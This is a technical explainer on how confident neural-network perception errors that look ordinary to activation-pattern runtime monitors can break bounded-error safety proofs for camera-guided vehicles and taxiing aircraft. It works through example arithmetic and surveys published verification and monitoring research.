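# Confident perception errors that activation-pattern monitors miss, and what they do to safety proofs

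## Perception, controller, proof and monitor

Many automated vehicles find their position with a neural network that turns each camera image into a number or a label, such as the vehicle's distance from the middle of the lane. Control software uses this output to steer. Cameras are cheap and the networks work well most of the time, but they are sometimes wrong, and nobody can predict exactly when.

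Engineers have two main safeguards against perception errors. Before the vehicle drives, they can prove mathematically that it will stay safe as long as the perception network's error never exceeds a stated size. While it drives, they can run a monitor, a second program that raises an alarm when the network's internal activity looks unlike anything recorded in training. Both safeguards fail if the network makes an error larger than the proof allows on an ordinary-looking image and its internal activity is ordinary too. The proof then no longer covers the vehicle, and the monitor raises no alarm.

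### From the camera to the wheels

A hypothetical vehicle has to stay within 1 metre of a painted centre line. A camera photographs the road ahead. The perception component, a neural network, uses the photograph to estimate the vehicle's offset, which is how far it is to the right or left of the line. The controller turns that estimate into a steering command, so an estimate of 0.3 metres to the right produces a small correction to the left. The vehicle moves, the camera takes another picture, and the cycle repeats. Engineers call this a closed loop because each output changes the next input.

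The state is the vehicle's true physical situation at one moment, or as much of it as matters for safety. For the invented vehicle, it is the true offset, *d*. The estimate, *d̂*, is the perception component's output, and the perception error is *d̂ − d*. If the vehicle is 0.2 metres to the right of the line and the network's output is 0.5, the perception error is 0.3 metres.

A real system of this kind is TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that guides aircraft along taxiways. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) describes its two outputs, the "cross track error" in metres and the "heading error" in degrees. Despite their names, both measure the aircraft's deviation from the centre line, not the network's mistakes. On 11,108 images from the industrial partner, the network's estimates were off by an average of 1.185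 metres in position and 7.86 degrees in heading, for an aircraft that must stay within 8 metres of the centre line.

One position can produce many different pictures, depending on the light, the weather and the condition of the camera. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, therefore write the closed loop with the environment as a separate ingredient:

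x(t+1) = f( x(t), g( h( x(t), E ) ) )

Here x is the state, E the environment, h the camera and network together, g the controller and f the physics of the vehicle. From the inside out, the functions follow the order described above. The camera takes a picture and the network produces an estimate, then the controller issues a command, and then the vehicle moves to a new position.

### What the proof establishes

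A closed-loop proof shows that controller, physical system and perception together never reach an unsafe state from any permitted starting point. For the invented vehicle, unsafe means an offset of 1 metre or more. The usual method is to find an invariant set, which is a set of safe states where every state leads only to states in the set, so the vehicle can never leave it. A thousand uneventful test drives cannot prove this, because they cover only some of the possible drives.

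Engineers can write down f and g as formulas, but h is the difficulty. To prove the network correct, one would first have to define a correct answer for every possible image, which nobody knows how to do. Technically every grid of pixel values is an image, but few make sense, and according to *CAMUS* (2019), a framework for specifying perception systems through simulators, one cannot describe which ones. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty and Bansal, 2022) raises the same problem for small 256-by-256-pixel colour images. No formula picks out the grids that show a taxiway, let alone those that show it from 2 metres left of its centre.

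*CAMUS* and *Generate and Verify* (2020) partly avoid this problem by starting from known positions or scene settings and generating the images from them. *CAMUS* uses a simulator, and *Generate and Verify* uses a decoder (a function from settings to images). The right answer is then known by construction, and verification software can check the network against it. But the result holds only for images the generator can produce, so the proof does not cover a stain or a repair that never appears in the generated scenes.

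Most closed-loop proofs replace the network with an assumption. The simplest is the bounded-error assumption, which states that the estimate never differs from the true state by more than a stated amount, say 0.2 metres for the invented vehicle. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) gives the maximum size of the error as an example of what a designer must know to build a robust controller. The proof then allows for any error within the bound, in either direction and at any moment. The largest bound the vehicle can tolerate depends on its controller and its physics.

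Miao and colleagues use a more flexible version, the perception contract, which assigns to each state a set of outputs that the network might produce there. Every actual output must fall inside the set (conformance), and any output from the set must keep the vehicle inside its invariant set (correctness). Correctness is a mathematical claim, but conformance depends on cameras, weather and a trained network, and in the earlier work that they review, researchers tested it on data because they could not prove it. Păsăreanu and colleagues replaced the camera and network with a table of measured error frequencies, which yields a probability of leaving the taxiway. Their analysis also relies on an empirical assumption, that the images in operation come from the same distribution as the test images.

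Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) state in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* that a guarantee that holds for a model carries over to the real machine if its assumptions hold for that machine, and otherwise applies only to the model. Their survey of 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance suggests that papers often leave these assumptions vague. Safety made up 27% of the guarantee labels, the largest share, while sensing and perception together made up only 8.5% of the assumption labels. The survey acknowledges that some perception assumptions were probably included in broader ones about the model, so the true share may be higher. Still, *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) calls the distance between such proofs and the validity of their assumptions in the deployed system a "fundamental gap".

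The invented vehicle's safety proof assumes perception errors of at most 0.2 metres. With an error of 0.6 metres, the theorem is still true but no longer applies to the vehicle, so the operator loses the guarantee. The error does not necessarily cause a crash. Chakraborty and Bansal point out that the same prediction error in a fast drone can be far more catastrophic near a wall than in an empty hallway.

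### What a monitor can check

A monitor has to check the bounded-error assumption from indirect signs, because it cannot compare the vehicle's estimate with the true offset on the road. The tutorial *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) points out that the truth is not available at run time. A vehicle with a reliable independent source for its offset would hardly need the network.

A runtime monitor is a program that runs beside the network during operation and raises an alarm when it finds a sign that the network may be wrong. *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) sorts monitors by whether they read the network's input, output or inner layers. An input monitor might test whether the image is statistically odd, and an output monitor might check the score attached to a label. Monitors of the inner layers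 read an image's activation pattern, which is the values, or the on/off states, of the neurons in a chosen layer. A familiarity monitor is an inner-layer monitor that accepts an image if its activation pattern resembles the patterns recorded in training.

Such monitors are meant mainly to detect out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the network's training data. An example is a snow-covered road when the training data contains only dry summer roads.

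On an alarm the system switches to a fallback, a safe action such as stopping or handing over to a simpler controller. In the TaxiNet study the system reads the camera again when a check fails, and after a set number of consecutive failures it aborts or goes to a fail-safe state. Păsăreanu and colleagues mention slowing down or notifying an operator as alternatives. Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, hand control to a separate fallback controller. All of these responses interrupt normal operation, and alarms can be frequent. The TaxiNet check passed 9,125 of the 11,108 images, so about 18% of a supposedly representative set failed it. A vehicle that stops too often is very safe but nearly useless, which limits how sensitive a monitor can be.

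### Four cases

An activation pattern is either familiar or unfamiliar, and the network's answer is either right or wrong. An answer is wrong if its error exceeds the proof's error bound, so under a bound of 0.2 metres, an answer that is off by 0.05 metres counts as right.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar pattern** | No alarm, and none needed | No alarm, and the vehicle steers by a bad estimate |
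| **Unfamiliar pattern** | False alarm and a needless fallback | Alarm, and the fallback takes over |

The problem is the silent errors in the top right cell, which are perception errors larger than the proof allows that raise no alarm. With a familiarity monitor, these are the wrong answers with familiar patterns. The bottom row has its own drawback, but there the monitor at least raises an alarm when the network is wrong.

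The table sorts activation patterns, and a strange image may produce an ordinary pattern because the network discards most of the information in an image as it computes its answer. Some out-of-distribution inputs therefore fall in the top row, where a familiarity monitor does not flag them.

Other silent errors occur on ordinary images. Schotschneider and colleagues call mistakes on inputs from the training distribution generalization errors, or in-distribution errors, and trace them to causes such as overfitting and too little variety in the training data. A network can often be wrong on images that engineers regard as normal. Păsăreanu and colleagues sorted the aircraft's heading into three classes and tabulated TaxiNet's answers on their representative images. TaxiNet chose the wrong class for 3,333 of 11,108 images, or 30% (calculated from the table). The classes are coarse, so some of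 those errors were small, and the table does not record whether the activations looked familiar.

Monitor research has mostly focused on problems other than the network's ordinary mistakes. Schotschneider and colleagues tabulate sixteen monitors, and by a count from their table, only three include such mistakes among the events they capture. One captures incorrect classifications, another missed objects, and the third in-distribution errors. Most of the others look for unfamiliar inputs, and a few look for images that an attacker has altered.

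### Why confident is not correct

A network that sorts images into classes usually gives each possible label a score between 0 and 1, and the scores add up to 1. A confident answer is one with a high score. The score reflects how strongly the network's calculation favours one label over the others on its list, and at run time that calculation does not use the true label. Engineers can calibrate the scores so that, over many images, about nine in ten answers with a score of 0.9 are right. Calibration is useful, but about one in ten of those answers is still wrong.

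Low confidence scores sometimes give a useful warning. In simulated rain and fog, Miao and colleagues found that an object detector's score for a nearby car dropped. In another of their scenes, the detector missed a vehicle entirely, and a missed object has no score. TaxiNet outputs plain numbers without confidence scores, so in a steering system like that one, a "confident" error is an incorrect estimate given with no sign of doubt.

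### Mistaking one line for another

Suppose that road workers have sealed a crack with tar on the invented vehicle's road. The seam runs parallel to the centre line, 1.5 metres to its left. In low sun the seam shines, and the network mistakes it for the centre line. The vehicle is on the real centre line, but the network estimates that it is 1.5 metres too far right, so the controller steers left. The estimate shrinks to zero as the vehicle reaches the seam, which is 1.5 metres from the real centre line and past the 1-metre limit. Its activations need not look unusual during this error, because the network learned to respond to long, thin, bright stripes on grey asphalt.

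Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal found almost this failure in a flight simulator. Their simulated Cessna taxied at 5 metres per second on a runway of Grant County International Airport, steering by the estimates of a TaxiNet network that read images from a wing-mounted camera. From one starting position in morning light, the network mistook a marking along the side of the runway for the centre line, and the aircraft steered towards it and left the runway. At night, from the same position, the marking was too dim to mislead the network, and the aircraft stayed on the runway. Darkness caused failures from other positions, where the network could not detect the centre line. The experiment did not record whether the activation patterns were familiar, so it does not show how a familiarity monitor would have responded to the misreading.

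Failures like this are also easy to miss in testing. The researchers found this one by computing the set of starting states that lead off the runway, which took about 15 hours. They estimated that simulating a million taxi runs would have taken about 70 days.

The best-documented road case is a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, on 23 March 2018. A Tesla Model X with its Autopilot lane-keeping engaged was approaching an exit lane that splits off to the left. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the car steered left into the gore, the paved no-traffic wedge between the exit and the main lanes, 5.9 seconds before impact. It gave no warning and hit the damaged crash barrier at the end of the gore at about 71 miles per hour. The driver, probably distracted by a game on his phone, did not react.

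The lines beside the gore had worn and faded. Tesla's engineers suspected that the system had briefly lost its lane prediction, had picked up a stronger line on the far side of the gore, or both. Picking up the wrong line would be a misreading like the tar seam, whereas software can notice and report a lost prediction. The NTSB could not establish the exact reason, and its report contains no record of the network's activations. The crash therefore shows that a lane-keeping system can follow a wrong path without an alert, but not whether the network's activations looked familiar.

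In June 2018 Tesla added an immediate alert for drivers with no hands on the wheel, triggered when the software detects unusual lane lines, or when it finds neither a valid lane nor a vehicle ahead to follow. The NTSB did not know whether the changes would have prevented the crash. An alert for unusual lines would help with a faded or broken marking, but it would be unlikely to react to a strong, ordinary line in the wrong place.

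## How an unflagged error breaks a bounded-error proof

The invented vehicle is simple enough that its safety proof takes a few lines of arithmetic. The same arithmetic shows what happens when the network makes an error that the proof does not allow, and how many frames with such errors the vehicle can tolerate.

### The proof

Let x be the vehicle's true offset in metres, positive to the right of the centre line. In each frame the perception component returns the estimate x + e, where e is the perception error. The controller moves the vehicle back by a fixed fraction k of the estimate, and wind and bumps add a small disturbance w:

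next x = x − k(x + e) + w

With k = 0.5, the controller corrects half of the estimated offset in every frame. The proof assumes that the perception error never exceeds 0.2 metres in either direction and that the disturbance never exceeds 0.05 metres. Multiplied out, the formula becomes:

next x = 0.5x − 0.5e + w

The next offset is therefore at most half the current one, plus 0.1 metres from the perception error, plus 0.05 metres from the disturbance. If the vehicle is within 0.3 metres of the line, its next offset is at most 0.15 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.3 metres. The same step applies to every later frame, so the region |x| ≤ 0.3 is an invariant set, well inside the 1-metre limit.

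For any k between 0 and 1, the edge of the region is the error bound plus the disturbance bound divided by k, which here is 0.2 + 0.05/0.5 = 0.3 metres. The perception error counts in full because a network that always reads 0.2 metres too far left makes the controller settle the vehicle 0.2 metres too far right. This controller can tolerate any error bound below 0.9 metres. A bound of 0.8 metres would be easier to satisfy than 0.2, but the proof would then guarantee only that the vehicle stays within 0.9 metres of the line. No bound that works for this controller covers an error of 1.2 metres.

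### One wrong frame, then two

Suppose the network mistakes a bright stripe 1.2 metres to the right of the centre line for the centre line. Its estimate is x − 1.2, so e = −1.2. If the vehicle is at the right-hand edge of its region, x = 0.3, the estimate is −0.9, which places the vehicle 0.9 metres to the left of the line. The controller moves the vehicle 0.45 metres to the right, the disturbance adds 0.05, and the vehicle is at 0.80 metres. A second wrong frame gives an estimate of −0.4, and the vehicle moves to 1.05 metres, which is outside the lane.

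If the network reads the next frame correctly, the vehicle recovers. Even with the largest permitted errors and disturbances, its offset falls from 0.80 to 0.55 metres, then to 0.425, and the excess over 0.3 metres halves with every correct frame. The vehicle stays in its lane as long as at least one correct frame comes between any two wrong ones. If wrong and correct frames alternate forever, the offset never exceeds 0.97 metres, even though half the frames are wrong by 1.2 metres. Two wrong frames in a row can take the vehicle out of its lane.

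Over the two wrong frames and a third, the controller receives estimates of −0.9, −0.4 and −0.15, which look like a successful return to the centre line. Only the jump at the start is odd, and a familiarity monitor does not detect it because it does not compare consecutive estimates.

The example exaggerates how fast a vehicle moves sideways, since no car shifts half a metre between frames at ten frames a second. A slower version has k = 0.05 and a disturbance of at most 0.005 metres. Its invariant set is the same, |x| ≤ 0.3, but the car leaves the lane only after 24 wrong frames in a row, or 2.4 seconds. Almost all the danger then comes from errors that last many frames.

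### What the monitor's silence implies

For the proof to cover the vehicle, the following must be true of every frame on which the controller acts:

accepted by the monitor ⇒ error at most 0.2 metres

The designer of a familiarity monitor takes the activation patterns recorded in training and builds an abstraction around them, such as a box that contains them all. By construction, this gives a different implication:

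pattern recorded in training ⇒ accepted by the monitor

Developers can prove this second statement, which is useful because it limits false alarms. Equivalently, an alarm always signals a pattern that was not in the training record. The statement implies nothing about a frame without an alarm.

Concluding that the error is small because the monitor raises no alarm would take two more steps, and both can fail. The first is to conclude that the activation pattern is close to a recorded one. This can fail because a box around the recorded values also contains combinations that no training image produced. If two neurons each ranged from 0 to 1 in training, the box accepts the pair (1, 0) even if the neurons always rose and fell together.

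Closeness to a recorded pattern would also have to mean that the answer is nearly right. The construction doesn't ensure this, because the recorded patterns contain no information about the network's errors. The monitor must accept a training image even if the network was off by 0.4 metres on it. The stripe is a worse case, because a vehicle on the centre line with a bright stripe 1.2 metres to its right gets roughly the same image as a vehicle 1.2 metres to the left of a real centre line. If the training data included vehicles that far to the left, the activation pattern may be the one the network should produce at that position, even though this vehicle is on the centre line.

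The vehicle raises no alarm when the bounded-error assumption fails, because it has no true offset to compare with its estimate. Li and colleagues require that an assumption be falsifiable, meaning that some observation could show it to be false. The bounded-error assumption is falsifiable, but only by someone with an independent measurement of the vehicle's position.

### Single errors and runs

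How much this matters depends on how often silent errors occur and how they are spread over time. Suppose the camera takes ten pictures a second, or 36,000 an hour, and the network's error exceeds the bound in one frame out of 10,000, or 3.6 frames an hour. A monitor with an error recall of 0.9 flags nine in ten of these, which leaves 0.36 silent errors an hour.

If the errors are independent of each other, the chance of an hour without any silent error is e^(−0.36), or about 0.70. Over a ten-hour shift, it falls to about 0.03. The proof's premise therefore almost certainly fails at least once per shift, but the vehicle leaves the lane only if two silent errors occur in a row. With independent errors, this happens about 0.0000036 times an hour, or once in about 32 years of continuous driving.

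Now suppose that the errors come in runs of five frames. The network still gets 3.6 frames an hour wrong, so there are 0.72 runs an hour. If the monitor either catches a whole run or misses all of it, and misses one run in ten, the vehicle meets 0.072 missed runs an hour. Five successive errors of −1.2 metres carry the vehicle out of its lane from any point in the invariant set, whatever the disturbance, so it leaves its lane about once every 14 hours.

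In a possible middle case, errors come in runs, but the monitor has an independent nine-in-ten chance of catching the error in each frame. The fallback takes over at the first alarm, so the vehicle is in danger only if the monitor misses the first two frames of a run.

| How the wrong frames fall | Chance that the error bound holds for an hour of unflagged driving | Lane departures per hour, at worst |
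|---|---|---|
| Single frames, independent | 0.70 | 0.0000036 |
| Runs of five, each frame caught or missed independently | 0.93 | 0.007 |
| Runs of five, caught or missed as a whole | 0.93 | 0.07 |

The error rate and error recall are the same in all three rows. The departure rate is 20,000 times as high in the last row as in the first, even though the proof's bounded-error assumption holds more often in the last row. The chance that this assumption holds is therefore, on its own, a poor measure of the vehicle's safety.

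Real vehicles are probably closer to the last row than to the first. Two pictures taken a tenth of a second apart show almost the same scene, and the network performs the same calculation on both. If it mistakes a stripe for the centre line in one picture, it will likely do so in the next, with a similar activation pattern and so a similar monitor output. This reasoning relies on how cameras and networks work, and measuring the effect for a particular vehicle would require recorded drives.

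### What published proofs require of the network

Researchers have stated the requirement on the perception component in several ways, some much weaker than a single number for all situations.

*Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (Dean, Matni and colleagues, 2019) derives the bound from two smaller assumptions. The network's error is small at the positions where engineers collected the training images, and it grows by at most S for each metre the vehicle moves away from one. Near a training position, the error is therefore at most the training error plus S times the distance from that position.

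The argument looks circular, because the vehicle stays near the training positions only if the errors are small. The paper's main theorem resolves this by requiring a controller that does not react too strongly to perception errors. Suppose the invented vehicle's network is off by at most 0.05 metres on the centre line, and S is 0.5. If the error is at most 0.2 metres, the vehicle stays within 0.3 metres of the line, as the proof showed. If the vehicle stays within 0.3 metres, the error is at most 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.2 metres. Each bound implies the other, so both continue to hold from frame to frame. With S = 1, no pair of bounds would do this, and the argument would give no guarantee. The paper also constructs examples in which a controller that breaks the condition makes the system unstable, so the condition is not just excess caution.

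The weak point is that the theory treats each image as a function of the vehicle's position. The paper remarks that the results extend to disturbances to which the network responds only mildly, such as random pixel noise. This does not cover a seam that shines only in low sun, which can raise the error at a training position from 0.05 metres to more than a metre. Like a familiar activation pattern, a familiar position does not guarantee a small error.

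Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, let the bound vary from image to image. A control barrier function is positive when the vehicle is in a safe state and falls to zero at the edge of safety. The controller may choose only commands that keep the value from falling too fast as it nears zero. The paper adds a safety margin to this condition that grows with ε(y), the largest possible error for image y, and with the size of the command. When the images are hard to read, the controller has to keep further from the edge and act more gently. If ε(y) becomes too large, there may be no command that satisfies the condition.

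A monitor that could compute a trustworthy error bound ε(y) for each image would give the proof the implication it needs. The paper does not build one, and it notes that a safety proof needs a bound at every point, while machine-learning theory usually concerns average error.

In the accompanying experiment, a simulated Segway balanced using a camera and a model trained on 800 labelled images, and the controller assumed an error bound of ε = 0.2. An ordinary barrier controller left the safe set, while the robust one stayed inside it. But the largest error the paper reports for the robust run is 0.201. If the two figures measure the same quantity, the error slightly exceeded the bound. The Segway stayed safe anyway, but its controller could not have detected this.

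### Starting from the safety requirement

Another approach starts from the safety requirement and works back to the errors that the vehicle can tolerate. When the invented vehicle is on the centre line, its next offset stays within 0.3 metres as long as the error is no more than 0.5 metres in either direction. At the right-hand edge, x = 0.3, it can tolerate an error of +0.8 metres but only −0.2 metres, because an estimate too far to the left sends it further right. The uniform bound of 0.2 metres is the tightest of these limits, applied everywhere.

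Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, automate a version of this calculation. They divide the vehicle's possible states into regions and use data from each region to find the network's typical output for each true value, including any systematic bias. An optimisation program then finds the largest range of outputs around that typical value for which the controller keeps the vehicle in the invariant set. They replace the network with these ranges and check the resulting system, including the controller's C code, with standard program-checking tools.

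The check is rigorous for the replacement, but the paper tests only on samples whether the real outputs fall within the ranges. In simulations of lane keeping and of a robot that drives between rows of corn, more than 90% of the network's outputs fell within the ranges under some conditions, but the match was poor in other parts of the state space. The paper attributes the poor matches to its strict safety requirement. For lane keeping, this usually means that the tracking error must never increase, which is more than the vehicle needs to stay in its lane. Outputs outside the ranges are therefore not necessarily dangerous, but the proof does not cover them.

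Hsieh and colleagues also warn against reading the match rate as a probability of safety, because they sampled the states and conditions uniformly. A vehicle on the road encounters them in different proportions and in a particular order.

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, go further and derive the requirement without any data about the network. They divide the taxiway into left, middle and right thirds, and the aircraft's heading into left, straight and right, which gives nine possible estimates. They assume the network can return any of the nine at any moment, and a program works out which sequences of estimates keep the aircraft safe.

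The result is a list of the estimates that are safe in each situation. If the aircraft is in the right third and pointing right, only three of the nine estimates are safe, because the controller must turn left. If it is in the right third and pointing straight, six are safe, including the wrong estimate "middle, straight". Păsăreanu and colleagues report that their industrial partner uses such lists to help write requirements for the network.

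They also turn the result into a monitor that uses only the sequence of estimates, and they confirm with a model checker that the monitored system never breaks the safety rules. This requires no assumption about the size of the network's errors because, in their model, the aircraft starts at a known position and each command moves it in a known way, so the sequence of commands reveals where it is. But a real aircraft drifts. If the invented vehicle estimated its position from its commands alone, a disturbance of 0.05 metres per frame could add up to a metre in 20 frames.

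Another drawback of the guarantee is that the probability of the monitor aborting the run tends to 1 as the run gets longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network.

### Proofs about generated images

Some closed-loop proofs, like those in *CAMUS* and *Generate and Verify*, generate images instead of assuming a bound on the error. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) trained a generative network on 10,000 simulated pictures of a 200-metre stretch of runway, each reduced to 8 by 16 pixels. The network produces a picture from the aircraft's position and heading, plus two free numbers that stand for other variation. Connecting it to the perception network creates a single network that maps a position to an estimate, which verification software can handle.

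Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position across its width, if its heading is not too far off. They also showed that, from a heading within 10 degrees of straight, it reaches a region near the centre within 16 seconds. The guarantee again covers only pictures that the generator can produce. To judge how much of reality this includes, they measured the distance from each training picture to the nearest generated one. This check cannot detect kinds of pictures that the training set lacks. They left other weather and times of day to future work.

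The runway is at Grant County International Airport, where Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal's simulated Cessna later followed the side marking. That failure does not refute the proof, because the two groups may have used different trained networks. The proof covers the generator's images of one stretch of runway, and the failure required a side marking and lighting that made it look like the centre line.

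More recent work has not removed this limit. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) still describes generative models of this type as the state of the art. In *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) replace the generator with explicit geometry and compute the reachable states under geometric changes to the image. They argue that the usual approach, which allows each pixel to change by a small amount, misses the structure of many real effects. A tar seam is a new object in the scene, so a proof of this type would cover it only if someone had thought to include it.

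### Requirements that count wrong frames

Whether a proof treats errors as isolated or consecutive depends on how it models time, and published models differ on this. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* draws the state of the environment at random at each time step. Taken literally, this is the case in the first row of the table, where an error in one frame has no effect on the chance of an error in the next. Hsieh and colleagues instead hold light, road surface and markings constant for a whole run, so a misleading condition lasts from start to finish. A shining seam falls in between, since it lasts for as long as the vehicle drives beside it.

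A proof could also state its premise in terms of runs of errors. The invented vehicle stays in its lane if no error exceeds 1.2 metres and no two successive errors both exceed 0.2 metres. By the same arithmetic as before, its offset is at most 0.97 metres after a wrong frame and 0.64 metres after a good one. If errors were independent, this premise would fail about 0.0000036 times an hour, compared with 0.36 for the original. If errors come in runs that the monitor misses, the premise fails as often as those runs occur, and each failure can take the vehicle out of its lane.

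Li and colleagues describe a proof with a premise of this form, in which at most k measurements may be missing in any window of m. However, software can detect a missing measurement but not a wrong one that looks normal. Premises about sequences are also unusual. In their survey, temporal logic formulas, the standard notation for statements about order and time, made up only 3% of the language features needed to write the assumptions.

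### Why wrong frames come in runs

Errors can come in runs because successive images are similar, but the control loop can also cause runs. A wrong estimate moves the vehicle, which may end up where the network is less reliable.

On the 11,108 images used by Păsăreanu and colleagues, TaxiNet placed the aircraft in the correct third of the taxiway 96% of the time when the aircraft was in the middle, 60% when it was in the right third and 32% when it was in the left third. When TaxiNet got the left or right third wrong, it nearly always reported "middle". Many of these mistakes are harmless, because the controller steers straight ahead and the aircraft stays in the same third. A rough calculation that combines the error frequencies with the list of safe estimates can identify the dangerous ones.

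When the aircraft is in the middle and pointing straight, no single estimate can break the safety rules. But about 29% of the estimates make the controller wrongly turn right, which takes the aircraft into the right third, pointing right. There, about 26% of the estimates on the next step are unsafe (both figures are calculated from the paper's tables).

These numbers are not accident rates. The model is coarse, since one command moves the aircraft by a third of the taxiway, and the calculation, like the paper, treats position and heading errors as independent. The frequencies also come from a collection of images, not a continuous run. The direction of the effect is still plausible, because networks tend to be trained on fewer images from unusual positions.

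Dean and colleagues showed the effect in 2019 by testing controllers in a driving simulator and on simple synthetic images, with 200 runs for each setting. Standard controllers, designed as if perception errors were ordinary noise, drove the system away from the positions in the training data, and the perception-control loop then failed. Controllers designed with the robustness condition kept the system near those positions, where the network's errors remained small.

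The side marking at Grant County can cause a run of errors in a third way. Once the aircraft steers towards the wrong line, that line stays in view, so the cause of the error persists until the aircraft leaves the runway.

A test on shuffled images cannot detect any of this, because it measures only how many frames the network gets wrong, and that number is the same in every row of the table. The number also depends on the controller. Dean and colleagues point out that if engineers collect data with one controller and use it to design another, the new controller will take the vehicle to different positions, and the network will receive different images. An error rate measured on the old drives may therefore be wrong with the new controller, and so may any estimate of silent errors based on it.

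## The case for monitors that accept familiar activations

The developers of familiarity monitors claim that a network's answer deserves trust only where the training data supports it, and that a small program can check for this support on every image. They did not claim that the monitors supply the implication that a bounded-error proof needs, and the monitors cannot supply it.

Training reduces a network's errors on images like those in the training set, and testing measures the errors that remain on similar images. If the training data contains nothing like a snow-covered road, some of the network's answers on such a road may still be right, but the developers could give no reason to rely on them. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) describes such a network as working "outside its comfort zone".

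A classifier can give high scores even to absurd inputs, so a high score does not show that an input resembles the training data. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and tested one on 10,000 pictures of clothing. It labelled around 4,000 as digits with a score between 0.95 and 1.

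An alarm from a familiarity monitor always means that the activation pattern is missing from the training record, a certainty that scores and statistical tests don't offer. Cheng and colleagues argue that this makes the monitor easier to certify. In automated driving, the test set will very likely differ from the real world, so a probability measured on it may no longer hold.

### Which neurons are on

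Many image networks pass their neurons' values through a function called ReLU, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. A neuron is on if its value is positive and off otherwise, so each image produces a string of 40 ones and zeros in a layer of 40 neurons. Cheng and colleagues monitor a layer close to the output, where neurons usually respond to high-level features, such as a wheel, instead of single edges. The image itself has far too many pixels to monitor in the same way.

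To build the monitor, the developers run the training images through the trained network once more. For each image that the network classifies correctly, they add its on/off pattern to the set for that class. In operation, the monitor checks whether the current pattern is in the set for the class the network predicts. In one of the paper's illustrations, a network labels a scooter as a car. No training car produced the scooter's pattern, so the monitor raises an alarm.

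Cheng and colleagues store each set as a binary decision diagram, a graph in which each bit of the pattern determines which of two branches to follow, ending at "in the set" or "not in the set". Patterns with parts in common share branches, so the graph can be much smaller than the full list. A lookup takes at most one step per neuron, however many images went into the set. In practice the diagrams work up to about 200 neurons. For wider layers, developers can monitor only the neurons that most influence the class in question, which they find by computing how much the class's output changes when each neuron changes slightly.

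The plain sets are too strict. Forty neurons have about 1.1 trillion possible on/off patterns, and 60,000 training images can produce at most 60,000 of them, so an ordinary new image may well produce a pattern that differs from the nearest recorded one in a bit or two. The monitor therefore also accepts every pattern within a chosen Hamming distance γ of a recorded one, meaning that the two differ in at most γ positions.

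The paper's example has three neurons and one recorded pattern, 001. The enlargement step puts a wildcard in each position in turn:

- −01 stands for 001 and 101
- 0−1 stands for 001 and 011
- 00− stands for 000 and 001

Together these make four patterns, 001, 101, 011 and 000, which are all the patterns at most one flip away from 001. The step takes little computation because a wildcard removes one test from the diagram. Applying it again, for γ = 2, adds 100, 010 and 111, so the monitor accepts seven of the eight possible patterns and only 110 still raises an alarm. At γ = 3 it accepts everything and is useless. In larger layers, each recorded pattern accounts for a much smaller share of the possible patterns. With 40 neurons and γ = 2, it makes the monitor accept 821 patterns out of about a trillion.

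The developers choose γ using a validation set of labelled images that the network did not train on. They raise γ step by step until an alarm is a fairly good sign of a wrong answer. On handwritten digits, the monitor flagged 7.66% of the validation images at γ = 0, and the network had misclassified about one in ten of the flagged images. At γ = 2, the monitor flagged only 0.6%, and the network had misclassified nearly one in three of those. On German traffic signs, where the developers built a monitor only for the stop sign, the share of flagged images fell from 32.92% at γ = 0 to 4.58% at γ = 3, and more than half of the remaining alarms were for misclassified images.

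These figures support the claim that unfamiliar patterns and wrong answers often occur together. But they measure how many alarms were justified, so they don't show how many errors the monitor missed. At γ = 2, the digit monitor flagged only about one in six of the network's errors (calculated from the paper's table).

Cheng and colleagues see another use for the monitor after deployment. If unseen patterns become frequent, the images on the road have probably drifted from the training data, and the developers should update the network. This works even if no single alarm is reliable, because it uses only the alarm rate.

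### Boxes around the recorded values

An on/off pattern records whether each neuron is active but not how strongly. In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) use the values themselves, so their method is not limited to ReLU networks. For each neuron in the monitored layer, they record the smallest and largest values over the training images of a class. These ranges form a box, and the monitor checks whether a new image's values fall inside it.

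Their small example has a layer of two neurons and two classes, here called A and B:

| Class | Values of the two neurons on the training images | Box |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0.30, 0.45), (0.38, 0.51), (0.40, 0.48), (0.52, 0.48) | 0.30 to 0.52 by 0.45 to 0.51 |
| B | (0.02, 0.33), (0.04, 0.30), (0, 0.27), (0, 0.30), (0, 0.39) | 0 to 0.04 by 0.27 to 0.39 |

Suppose a new image produces the values (0.45, 0.50). If the network labels it A, the monitor accepts the label. If the network labels it B, the monitor raises an alarm, because it checks only the boxes of the predicted class. An image with the values (0.2, 0.4) is outside both boxes, so the monitor raises an alarm under either label. An on/off monitor would accept that image under both labels, because the image turns both neurons on, as do some training images in each class.

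A single box per class often contains a lot of empty space, like the box in the previous section that accepted the pair (1, 0). Henzinger and colleagues reduce the empty space by grouping the recorded points of a class into clusters and drawing a separate tight box around each. They use k-means, a standard method that assigns each point to the nearest of k centres, and increase k until another cluster brings too little improvement. The monitor accepts an image if any box of the predicted class contains it.

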